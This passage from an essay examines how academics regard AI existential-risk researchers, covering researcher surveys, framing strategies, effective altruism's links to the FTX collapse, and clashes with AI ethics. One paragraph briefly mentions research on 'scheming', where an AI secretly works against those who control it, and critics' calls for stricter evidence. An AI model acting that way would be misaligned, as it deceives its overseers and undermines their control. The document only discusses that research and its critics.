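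Gates was more systematic, emailing researchers who had papers at the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. By the time of the Stanford talk, Gates had interviewed 86 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each, between 2 February and 4 March 2022. Most were men and senior graduate students in the United States or Europe. Gates asked when they expected AI with the cognitive abilities of a chief executive, then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and would have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

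About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Many agreed with the argument about designers' intentions, partly because they saw the same problem in present systems. Fewer accepted the argument about switching off, which implied that the systems were dangerous. Some said that developers would test a system first, or that people could physically stop it. Most had never thought about AI fifty years ahead, and Gates remarked that their jobs gave them little reason to. These are ordinary disagreements. The talk reports little scorn apart from the irritation with the Terminator, though people rarely sneer at an interviewer. Gates also said that the invitation had not mentioned AI safety, which avoided attracting only people with a view on it, but that very few people replied and those who did were probably friendlier than average.

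Other accounts from machine learning are harsher. Around the same time, researchers who wanted more technical safety work called "safety" and "alignment" "generally toxic words" in the field, and said that people often derided discussions of superintelligence as ungrounded or as science fiction. A reader objected that a 2016 survey of AI researchers seemed to show friendlier attitudes. One of the researchers replied that the remark rested mainly on a colleague's years of experience, and that surveys do not always convey how people feel about a research area or those who work in it. He had a point, since someone can agree in a survey that an argument identifies an important problem and still look down on the person who makes it.

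His account agrees with those of Krueger and Saphra, who told Transformer that academics had thought the field "very fringe" and its members a bit like religious recruiters. All of these sources work in machine learning and sympathise with at least part of the safety agenda, and people who felt rebuffed may remember it better than people who were ignored. But they also report improvement, which people with a grievance have less reason to invent. Hobbhahn found the conversations much easier than three years before, and Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

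### A test of eight texts

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave eight introductory texts and talks to about 28 machine learning researchers, randomly selected from authors at three large conferences. They asked the researchers how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative they found it. The participants preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt about how AI systems change as they grow. The least popular were an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a talk by Joe Carlsmith called "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI". In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

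The result matches Hobbhahn's experience, but the design can't show that the word "extinction" caused the low scores. Participants could see who wrote each piece, and everyone received the eight pieces in the same order. Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces differed from Steinhardt's in several ways, including how they argued and how directly they discussed existential risk. Gates's own Stanford talk was one of the eight and came second. A reader calculated that the gap between first and second place, 5.7 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale, could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the top and bottom of the ranking is more credible than any single position in it.

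Field ran a similar test. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. The passages were a measured explanation by Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology in general, and a magazine article that did not discuss extinction. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the four changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a modest effect. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another saw the same "bullshit thinking" as in Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil's predictions seem to have made some researchers suspicious of any argument that extrapolates from a trend.

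### How isolated a concerned researcher was

A researcher who worries about AI catastrophe may wrongly feel alone in their department. The best evidence on this comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents gave their own opinions and guessed what share of the field would agree with each statement. The survey included these guesses partly because a young researcher might avoid an important topic in the mistaken belief that the community doesn't value it.

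A survey of natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, analysed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. The survey team deliberately left AGI undefined, but the term usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. And 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison.

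Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than average to agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. Michael and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have been thinking of the harm technology already does to them. The figures fit badly with the stereotype that researchers who worry about AI are men influenced by science fiction.

Respondents expected the field to divide on whether AGI mattered, and their guesses were fairly accurate. So if pluralistic ignorance was keeping NLP researchers quiet about AGI in 2022, it wasn't because the field as a whole underestimated how many people thought the subject mattered. Individuals may still have been wrong. Across the whole survey, the people who were completely confident in their guesses missed by about 21 percentage points on average, more than any other group. Respondents were much less accurate about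 scaling. On average they guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did.

The 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible. Americans made up 58% of them, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, where arguments about AGI were loud. The statements also covered views on AGI but not the standing of people who work on it. A student can guess correctly that most of the field takes AGI seriously and still have a supervisor who doesn't.

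Field's survey found even wider agreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. In the detailed results, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%). About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, some of whom Field had recruited through the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported his study. Even if all of them agreed, excluding them would lower the figure only to about 75%.

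The same respondents were less alarmed than that suggests. Some 43% thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 42% that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned, as 77% did, and that the risks are overstated. These people would probably approve of a colleague who studies catastrophic risk but be uncomfortable with one who gives interviews about the end of the world.

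Field also asked how well respondents knew AI safety terms. For "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip machine, 63% had never heard the term or knew it only by name. People who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field concludes that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who think the field is silly have little reason to learn its terms. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, one would expect a clear explanation to help more than Field's passages did.

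The largest of these surveys, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), found a much smaller figure. The team, from a University College London department that studies science and technology as social activities, wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints in June and July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and they analysed 4,260 completed responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and job losses.

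The team sorted the answers by hand, and the size of each category depends on how they grouped them. They counted alignment and control separately, at 4.0%. If no answer fell into both categories, the two total 7.4%. Adding answers about human disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears would bring the total to 12% at most, although some of these were vague (one person wrote only that AGI was the most interesting worry). Combining the various kinds of misuse in the same way gives nearly 25%, so misuse is well ahead however the answers are grouped.

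Science fiction came up in the answers too, mainly as a complaint. One respondent was not worried about a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario" but about what people would do with far more stupid systems. Another objected that people talk about AI as if they lived in a sci-fi film. Hype accounted for 5.1% of the answers, so more researchers named exaggeration than extinction as their greatest worry. Some meant companies that oversell their products, but others would count a colleague's paper on extinction as hype.

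### Why the surveys give such different pictures

| Survey | Who answered | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, fielded 2022 | 327 NLP researchers | AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 36% agreed |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
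| Field, published 2025 | The same 111 | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, fielded 2024 | 3,718 authors of AI-related preprints | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

One person could consistently belong to the majority in Field's survey, the 36% in the NLP survey and the 96.6% in the London survey. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. She agrees that researchers should be concerned and finds a catastrophe plausible, but when she can name only one worry, she writes "misinformation" because it is happening now. Asking people whether they agree with a statement tends to overstate their concern, since agreeing takes little effort and people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. Open questions tend to understate it because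 they record only what comes to mind first.

O'Donovan and colleagues prefer the open question. They criticise the AI Impacts surveys, which ask researchers for the probability of human extinction, because asking for a number treats respondents as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The complaint is reasonable, but the London team also wanted to use its result to influence policy. It calls the 3% a corrective to the emphasis on speculative risks and, like supporters of the distraction argument, wants policymakers to concentrate on present ones. Karanam, who did most of the coding, gives a more interesting reading in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She thinks the answers about extinction and control show that the language of existential risk has spread beyond a niche in Silicon Valley. About 126 people mentioned extinction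 or something close to it in answer to the open question.

How isolated a worried researcher appears depends heavily on the survey used. Suppose she has nine colleagues. If each independently has a 36% chance of finding an AI catastrophe plausible, the chance that none does is under 2%. If each instead has a 3.4% chance of naming extinction as the greatest worry, the chance that none does is 73%. She could therefore expect at least one colleague to accept that the danger is possible, but probably none to share her priorities. Real colleagues' views are not independent, and a department that hires people with similar views is more likely to have either several who share hers or none.

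None of the three teams asked respondents what they thought of a colleague who works on extinction. Someone who worries most about job losses may respect that colleague or think her a crank. The results do make it unlikely that most AI researchers who answer surveys regard the whole subject as absurd. They can't show whether the same is true in a philosophy or economics department, where few people have published on AI and the film may be the only version of the argument anyone knows.

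### Describing the work as something else

Researchers usually respond to the charge by leaving extinction out. Hobbhahn advises them to begin with a technical problem such as interpretability and to use academic language, and he found it easier not to mention existential risk unless asked. Others describe their work as reliability or as robustness, which means that a system keeps working in conditions unlike those it was trained on. The researchers who called "safety" a toxic word thought it was already becoming more respectable because people associated it with these topics.

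Hobbhahn's conversations and the test of eight texts provide thin but fairly consistent evidence that this makes colleagues more interested. The evidence that it changes what they do is weaker. Hobbhahn reports that even people who agreed that the problem was very large rarely changed their research. Nobody seems to have compared how a department treats two similar researchers who describe the same project differently.

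The Stanford interviews also show that a franker approach does not always end badly. The interviewer spent much of each conversation arguing that advanced AI could be dangerous and often pushed back against objections. Five or six months later, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. People may exaggerate such effects to please an interviewer they liked, and an hour's private conversation allows far more explanation than a grant summary.

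A technical description is sometimes accurate, and an author need not state every motive in the abstract. The description is less candid when concern about extinction is the author's main reason for choosing the problem and thinking it deserves funding. Referees then assess a justification she doesn't much care about instead of the one that persuaded her. If colleagues find out later, perhaps from a blog post or a funder's website, they may feel they were targets of the kind of recruitment Saphra described.

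The label also affects which work gets done. A reader of the text test noted that the better-liked pieces contained less about existential risk, and worried that gentler introductions would lead people to topics with less bearing on it. Someone who hears only about robustness might spend a career making image classifiers work in fog, which would be useful but has little to do with a system that resists control.

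Many of the people Hobbhahn spoke to were more interested in describing their existing topic as AI safety than in changing it. He thought this understandable for a PhD student, who has limited time and needs publications, and admitted having done it himself. But relabelling old work makes the field look bigger than it is, and gives sceptics a fair reason to think that "safety" is a fashionable word for whatever somebody was already doing. It also muddles a term that was unclear to begin with. Hobbhahn often met academics who assumed that AI safety meant fairness, medical AI or self-driving cars.

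Researchers who move into a technical field also face people who know it well. Hobbhahn found that universities already had a rich literature on interpretability and robustness, and that safety researchers sometimes reinvented what was in it. Transformer reports the same complaint from NLP researchers, who say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, one branch of interpretability research, "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. A referee who rejects a paper for that reason is judging its scholarship, so giving the work a more respectable label won't help.

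Another reader of the text test objected that the search for better wording assumed the arguments were correct and only the presentation needed work. Many of the machine learning researchers in the test seemed to know the basic case already but not accept it, and the reader wanted to know why. Calling the work reliability research avoids their objections without answering them. Hobbhahn had moved some way towards this view by the time he wrote. At first he tried to convince academics that AI safety mattered. Later he only explained why some people believe it does and let academics draw their own conclusions, and he found himself readier to take criticism because he no longer assumed he was right.

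## Ties to effective altruism and the FTX collapse

Much of the money for AI existential risk work comes from donors close to effective altruism (EA), and researchers are expected to name their funders in their papers' acknowledgements. Colleagues who distrust EA can therefore easily spot people they associate with it, even when an abstract doesn't mention extinction. These colleagues had more reason for distrust after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder, one of EA's biggest donors, turned out to have stolen from his customers.

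### How researchers become linked to the movement

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put at least $205 million into work on advanced AI, funding universities and individual researchers as well as non-profits, according to Transformer, which Coefficient also funds. People in EA do only a small part of the work on global health and animal welfare, but they dominate AI safety, partly because they took up the subject early. A malaria researcher can usually find a funder with no connection to EA, but an alignment researcher has fewer alternatives, so a Coefficient grant is weak evidence of the recipient's beliefs.

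Some people acquire ties to effective altruism (EA) as students. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, and applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. A small circle of EA-aligned donors funds MATS and ARENA, another training programme. A sceptical professor who sees MATS on a doctoral student's CV may associate the student with EA, even if the student went only for supervision in interpretability.

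Staff also move between funders and research groups. METR, a non-profit that tests what the most advanced models can do, has hired people from Coefficient, from the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy and from the EA careers service 80,000 Hours. METR grew out of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded that organisation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Many safety researchers around San Francisco also have friends or partners at the AI companies.

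Transformer's sources mostly thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith. Academics often marry each other too, and couples' difficulty finding jobs at the same university is known as the "two-body problem". But an editor in a large discipline can usually find a referee who has never met the author, which is harder in a field this small.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, begins with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings, all without having to join anything called effective altruism. Ahmed argues that understanding how this community connects its moral convictions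 to its factual claims is crucial to evaluating those claims. This is sensible advice for a referee deciding where to look for mistakes, but a hurried colleague could easily judge a paper by its author's background instead of reading it.

Another group of researchers has made a narrower complaint about experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against the people who control it. Most of these papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. The critics think such authors may read too much into their results, as researchers on ape language did fifty years ago. They take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter evidence for it. Better-controlled experiments can address that complaint, but not objections to an author's social ties.

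### A survey and an appointment

In January 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that included questions about human extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers said the questions were slanted towards alarm. The article noted that Open Philanthropy and another effective altruism funder had paid for some of AI Impacts' work, and that some researchers suspected the movement had influenced the framing.

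Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, which he thought came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions told respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to beat humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it because the questions about extinction never specified how it would happen. Both criticised the wording, which anyone can check by reading the questionnaire. AI Impacts' funding might explain why it chose these questions, but it doesn't affect how good they are.

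Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, said it was probably hard to head off the criticism that "we are EAs". "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," she added. She pointed out she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and beliefs at AI Impacts varied more than people thought. The piece is much better evidence of an open mind than a denunciation would be, though neither would change where the funding came from.

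In March 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), known for measurement science, was setting up an AI Safety Institute, and officials expected Christiano to get a senior post there. According to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, NIST staff and scientists threatened to resign because they feared that his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity.

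The report rests on at least two unnamed sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It doesn't specify how many people threatened to leave or whether the sources were NIST employees. One source complained that officials had rushed the appointment through without telling anyone, which would annoy staff whoever the candidate was. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for tasks the president had given the institute, including work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But he sympathised with the scientists, whose agency had always done careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical dangers.

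If the report is accurate, the episode is closer to a dispute over an academic appointment than anything else in this section, because specialists were objecting to a future colleague partly over the people he associated with. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo still named Christiano head of AI safety the following month. She had the authority to overrule the scientists, but few deans would be so quick to impose a professor on a department that had threatened to walk out.

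### The bankruptcy

Sam Bankman-Fried had promised to give away his fortune, partly to protect humanity from existential risk. In 2022 FTX's charitable arm started the Future Fund, which gave money to organisations, research, media projects and individuals. Ahmed and colleagues credit it with helping to bring ideas about existential risk into the mainstream that year. Bankman-Fried was something of a celebrity within effective altruism. At a London conference in 2022, somebody handed out hundreds of stickers of him on a bean bag with the words "what would SBF do?", possibly as a joke about how much people admired him.

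FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team had resigned by then, and the fund closed. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The collapse could hurt researchers in two ways. Some lost money they had counted on, and a postdoc whose grant disappears may have to leave academic research even if nobody thinks any less of them. Others may have lost standing because people now connected their subject with a fraud. Hussinger and Pellens found that biomedical researchers lost citations after a co-author's misconduct. Scholars with Future Fund grants had a weaker link to the wrongdoing, since they had only accepted money, and most people who work on AI risk hadn't received any. However, Bankman-Fried had publicly given existential risk as a reason for making money, so people who disliked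 him could easily come to dislike the cause.

### What the surveys measured

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed the EA community in December 2022 with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and runs EA conferences. Of the 1,312 people who answered questions about FTX, 38% said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with EA publicly, and 31% said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders. Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's principles. At least 13% were therefore less likely to associate with EA publicly but reported no new concerns about its principles. Some were presumably protecting their reputations, though others may have been angry with the organisations.

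People who cared more about long-term causes, which included AI risk, were less likely to say they would keep their distance from EA. They may have been more committed to it or had more friends and colleagues in it. The survey probably missed many people who had already left, and it measured what members expected to do, not what outsiders thought of them.

*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 forum post introduced by Ben West, then interim head of CEA, reports on a Rethink Priorities poll of American university students conducted between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 students who had encountered EA, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. A commenter objected that these questions would miss many people whose opinion of EA had fallen, and that asking whether they had any concerns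 about EA would have been better.

Rethink Priorities also surveyed the general public and some better-educated groups. About 99% of those who had heard of EA didn't mention FTX, and attitudes to EA were still positive on average. But the few people who knew of both rated EA far lower than those who knew only of EA. The gap between the two groups' averages was 1.5 times the typical spread of individual answers (d = −1.5), though this estimate is very uncertain. If the ratings followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average person who knew of both would rate EA lower than about 93% of those who knew only of EA. This doesn't show that FTX caused the gap, because people who follow financial scandals may already have been suspicious of rich donors.

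The post concluded that FTX hadn't affected sentiment towards EA very much overall. Most people had never heard of EA, which makes this a fair conclusion for the public as a whole and also explains why organisers' impressions could be much gloomier than the averages. If an organiser talks to 20 students who know of EA, and each has a 5.6% chance of bringing up FTX, there is a 68% chance that at least one will, and the organiser is likely to remember that conversation.

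*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (October 2023) compiled public data on what people did and reached a more negative conclusion. The EA newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month afterwards. The number of donors to EA Funds, which had previously grown every year, was about 20% lower in September 2023 than a year earlier. New pledges through Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away a share of their income, fell by about 70%. One of the 19 searches that Google listed as most closely related to "effective altruism" was clearly negative in early 2022, compared with eight of 19 in the summer of 2023, including "effective altruism cult".

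People who ran some of these programmes replied that the compilation overstated the damage. A staff member at 80,000 Hours said that several of its figures had dipped in early 2023 and recovered by the third quarter. The months before the collapse had been unusually busy for EA, partly because of a bestselling book on longtermism, so some decline was likely anyway. The head of Giving What We Can thought FTX had done more harm than many in EA recognised, but his board had told him to pause campaigns at the time of year when people give most, so pledges fell partly because the charity asked fewer people. He also found that his best advocates had become less willing to speak up for it, because they were the most likely to know about FTX and the controversies that followed. The same may have happened in universities, where one respected colleague willing to defend the subject can make a large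 difference.

More recent figures come from Pulse, a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 American adults run between February and April 2025. About 12% claimed to have heard of EA, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. After checking people's explanations of EA, the researchers estimated that only 1–2% really knew of it. Of these, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Among people who passed this stricter test, those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 for those who hadn't. The gap had lasted more than two years, though the latest comparison is based on only about 55 to 110 people. Awareness of FTX had fallen by three percentage points since the previous summer, to 16%, so the problem may fade as people forget.

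An organiser at EA Netherlands, the Dutch effective altruism (EA) association, accepted that few people know of EA and that most who do like it, but was almost certain that EA had lost "significant credibility" with the people who mattered most to the group's work. Friendly organisations had told EA Netherlands that they didn't want to be publicly associated with it because the name put off their own partners, especially in the United States. The organiser wouldn't name these organisations, so readers can't check how many there were or whether they had other concerns. Still, a few partners can matter more to a small organisation than public opinion does, just as a hiring panel's views matter more to a candidate.

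### Why none of this settles what faculty think

None of these surveys sampled university faculty as a group. The United States has about 1.5 million college teachers and 260 million adults, so a representative sample of 5,600 adults would include about 32 college teachers. Only a few of them would know what EA is, and fewer would have an opinion about a colleague who studies extinction risk from AI. A commenter on the June 2023 post asked whether anyone had studied machine learning researchers and academics at leading universities, and guessed that their impressions "could be (much) more negative". West knew of no plans for such a study but agreed that it would be useful.

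The later Pulse survey doesn't settle the question, but it gives an indirect reason to think the commenter was right. Awareness of EA was higher among Americans with more formal education, and higher still among those who had attended certain elite universities. Professors are likely to be similar, especially philosophers, who helped to found the movement. The surveys suggest that ignorance of EA protected its reputation among the public. Philosophy departments probably have less of that protection, because more of their members will know of both EA and FTX, and the surveys found the lowest opinions among the small group who did.

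Even a good 2023 survey of why faculty avoided existential risk research would have had trouble separating the effect of FTX's collapse from that of a controversy over Nick Bostrom. In January of that year, Bostrom apologised for an old email that contained offensive remarks about race, and some readers found the apology inadequate. Newspapers covered FTX far more, but the Bostrom controversy may have mattered more in universities because he was a professor at Oxford and the best-known academic in the field.

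OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy, probably raised the standing of AI risk researchers. Within months, people who had never thought about advanced AI were asking whether it was dangerous. If FTX had lowered the researchers' standing by a similar amount, a comparison between 2022 and 2023 would show no change. Another commenter on the October compilation argued that EA's own figures could hide a loss even if they stayed flat, because interest in AI risk grew so fast in 2023 that the movement should have grown too. But it is also uncertain how much of the falls FTX caused, because inflation was high and the price of cryptocurrency had dropped well before FTX failed. The compiler blamed FTX mainly because the falls began so soon after the bankruptcy and appeared in so many different measures. That is a reasonable argument about the movement's activity,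 but it is weak evidence about professors' opinions.

### Attacks by officials and investors

Criticism of EA became political in the United States after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, accused the company in a post of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. *Department of War: "We don't trade with ants"*, on the movement's forum, reproduces his post. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) attributes the contract dispute to two exceptions that the company wanted to the military's use of its models.

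The attacks grew in the autumn of 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* traces the quarrel to a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to its concern for farmed animals, and Sacks described EA-linked organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, argued that EA was the ideology behind the AI safety movement and was trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that he cited Bankman-Fried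 as a warning that EA's language can hide self-interest.

Some critics have published long lists of connections. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which examines the people behind a 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Its evidence against one non-profit leader includes an EA Forum account opened in 2015, a talk at an EA conference in 2016 and a job at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the Future Fund. He worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, more than a year after the Future Fund closed. Few people in AI safety would be free of ties to Bankman-Fried if a grant to a future employer counted as one.

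A list like this can still be useful, since the grants and jobs are matters of record and readers of a letter about AI regulation may reasonably want to know who paid for the campaign. But inferring a shared plan from shared funding is weak, because people who agree about a danger tend to take money from the same donors without anyone coordinating them. DataRepublican makes a similar leap in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. The post generalises from a Rethink Priorities project that compared the moral importance of different species, and concludes that effective altruists "do not necessarily consider themselves to be humanity's advocates". An interpretability researcher with a Coefficient grant may have no view on how species compare.

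It's hard to know how this affects academics. American professors are mostly on the left, and some may feel more sympathy for a movement that the Trump administration dislikes. But The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine contemptuous of the White House, still calls EA "extremely useful to the ultrarich seeking to amass power". A researcher in a left-leaning department could therefore face suspicion as an ally of billionaires while officials in Washington accuse the same people of sabotaging American technology. At an EA conference in New York in October 2026, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes told AFP that the movement's AI safety work was valuable and that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. He had chosen to attend, so his opinion isn't a guide to what other geneticists think.

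### Giving up the label

Many people now avoid calling themselves effective altruists. Some who used the label before November 2022 began calling themselves "EA-adjacent", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom AFP describes as a key figure in EA's early days, now distances himself from the movement. The obvious reason is to avoid a penalty. One forum user had heard several reports of people losing out on AI policy jobs because of their history in EA, and worried that this would discourage others from working on the movement's causes. Another user asked how the applicants knew. Employers seldom explain a rejection, so a candidate can easily blame EA for a decision that had more to do with the other applicants.

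People can also have honest reasons to refuse the label. EA has no leader, and one conference participant told AFP that it is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Somebody who took a grant from an EA donor to study neural networks may never have belonged to the movement. One person first learned about EA from the FTX scandal, then read its main authors, joined a reading group and began giving 5% of his income to effective charities. He still calls himself EA-adjacent because he has serious objections to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being.

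A writer sympathetic to EA has criticised denials of ties to the movement as evasive. Some prominent figures with years of involvement answer questions about EA as if they had barely heard of it, although anyone can look up their old talks and forum posts. He suggests explanations including cautious advice from communications staff, a private definition under which only fanatics count as effective altruists, and the shock of seeing the movement's most famous donor exposed as a fraud. He thinks the denials do more damage than the ties, which most outsiders would accept if the person admitted having been involved and having some sympathy for the ideas.

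He also sees a free-rider problem, in which each person who drops the label may be acting sensibly, but together they make the group's reputation worse. Suppose that 100 researchers call themselves effective altruists and ten of them are an embarrassment. If half of the other 90 drop the label, the share who are an embarrassment rises from 10% to 18%, and keeping the label does more damage to everyone else's reputation.

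His advice is probably too optimistic for an assistant professor. He thinks outsiders barely remember FTX, and the surveys support him for most Americans. But a colleague who asks a job candidate about EA has heard of it and may well already have a view. If a candidate denies a connection and the committee then finds one, it has a fair reason to distrust her, which a grant from Coefficient wouldn't give it. It is safer for a philosopher to say that Coefficient pays for her postdoc and that she doesn't consider herself part of the movement. The committee can confirm the funding from her acknowledgements.

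## The dispute with AI ethics and the charge of serving technology companies

Colleagues may object to existential risk as a subject even when a philosopher is open about her funding. They may think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI systems already harm, that it comes from people with repugnant ideas, or that it serves technology companies' interests. These objections come most often from researchers in AI ethics, who study unfair algorithms, surveillance and the treatment of workers.

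### Two research traditions

The two communities look for different causes when AI goes wrong. Suppose a hiring tool rejects more women than men. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers tend to diagnose a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see a social system that has long treated people unequally. A safety researcher would try to correct what the tool optimises, but an ethics researcher would also ask who chose to use it, whose past decisions it learned from and how a rejected applicant can appeal. The ethics approach draws heavily on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. It also covers the labour behind AI systems. A profile in TIME reports that Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and her colleagues study the industry's dependence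 on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South.

The complaint that speculative fears use up resources predates ChatGPT, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces it to at least 2016. The complaint grew much louder in the spring of 2023, when Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned about the dangers of large language models. That May, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), urged readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been warning about AI's existing risks for many years. People who had spent those years documenting biased systems understandably resented the attention that newcomers got for a danger nobody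 had observed.

Engineers have a separate complaint that AI ethics recommendations can be too vague to use. For example, a programmer can't tell from a call for "justice" which line of code to change.

The dispute matters most to existential risk researchers in law, philosophy, sociology, science studies and bioethics, because AI ethics uses those disciplines' methods and recruits from them. A machine learning department can judge an alignment paper by its experiments, but a sociology journal will probably send a paper on AI to a referee who studies bias or surveillance, and that referee may already think the author is working on the wrong problem.

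Published criticism from these fields is easy to find. A *Journal of Medical Ethics* article led by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker argued that predictions of distant disaster distract from discrimination, labour exploitation and misinformation (summarised in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*). BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a medical ethics blog post, complains that catastrophe "sells too well" and links it to effective altruism and longtermism. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a participant from the arts and humanities said that Bostrom's and the physicist Max Tegmark's stories were easy to talk about but not necessarily the greatest risk.

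In the harshest example, the conference paper *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Grba associates existential risk studies with "intellectual charlatanism" and "dubious academic research", though he allows that the field is not monolithic. Someone who shares Jecker's disagreement about priorities could still vote to hire an existential risk researcher, which is harder to imagine of someone who thinks the field is full of charlatans.

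### How separate the two communities are

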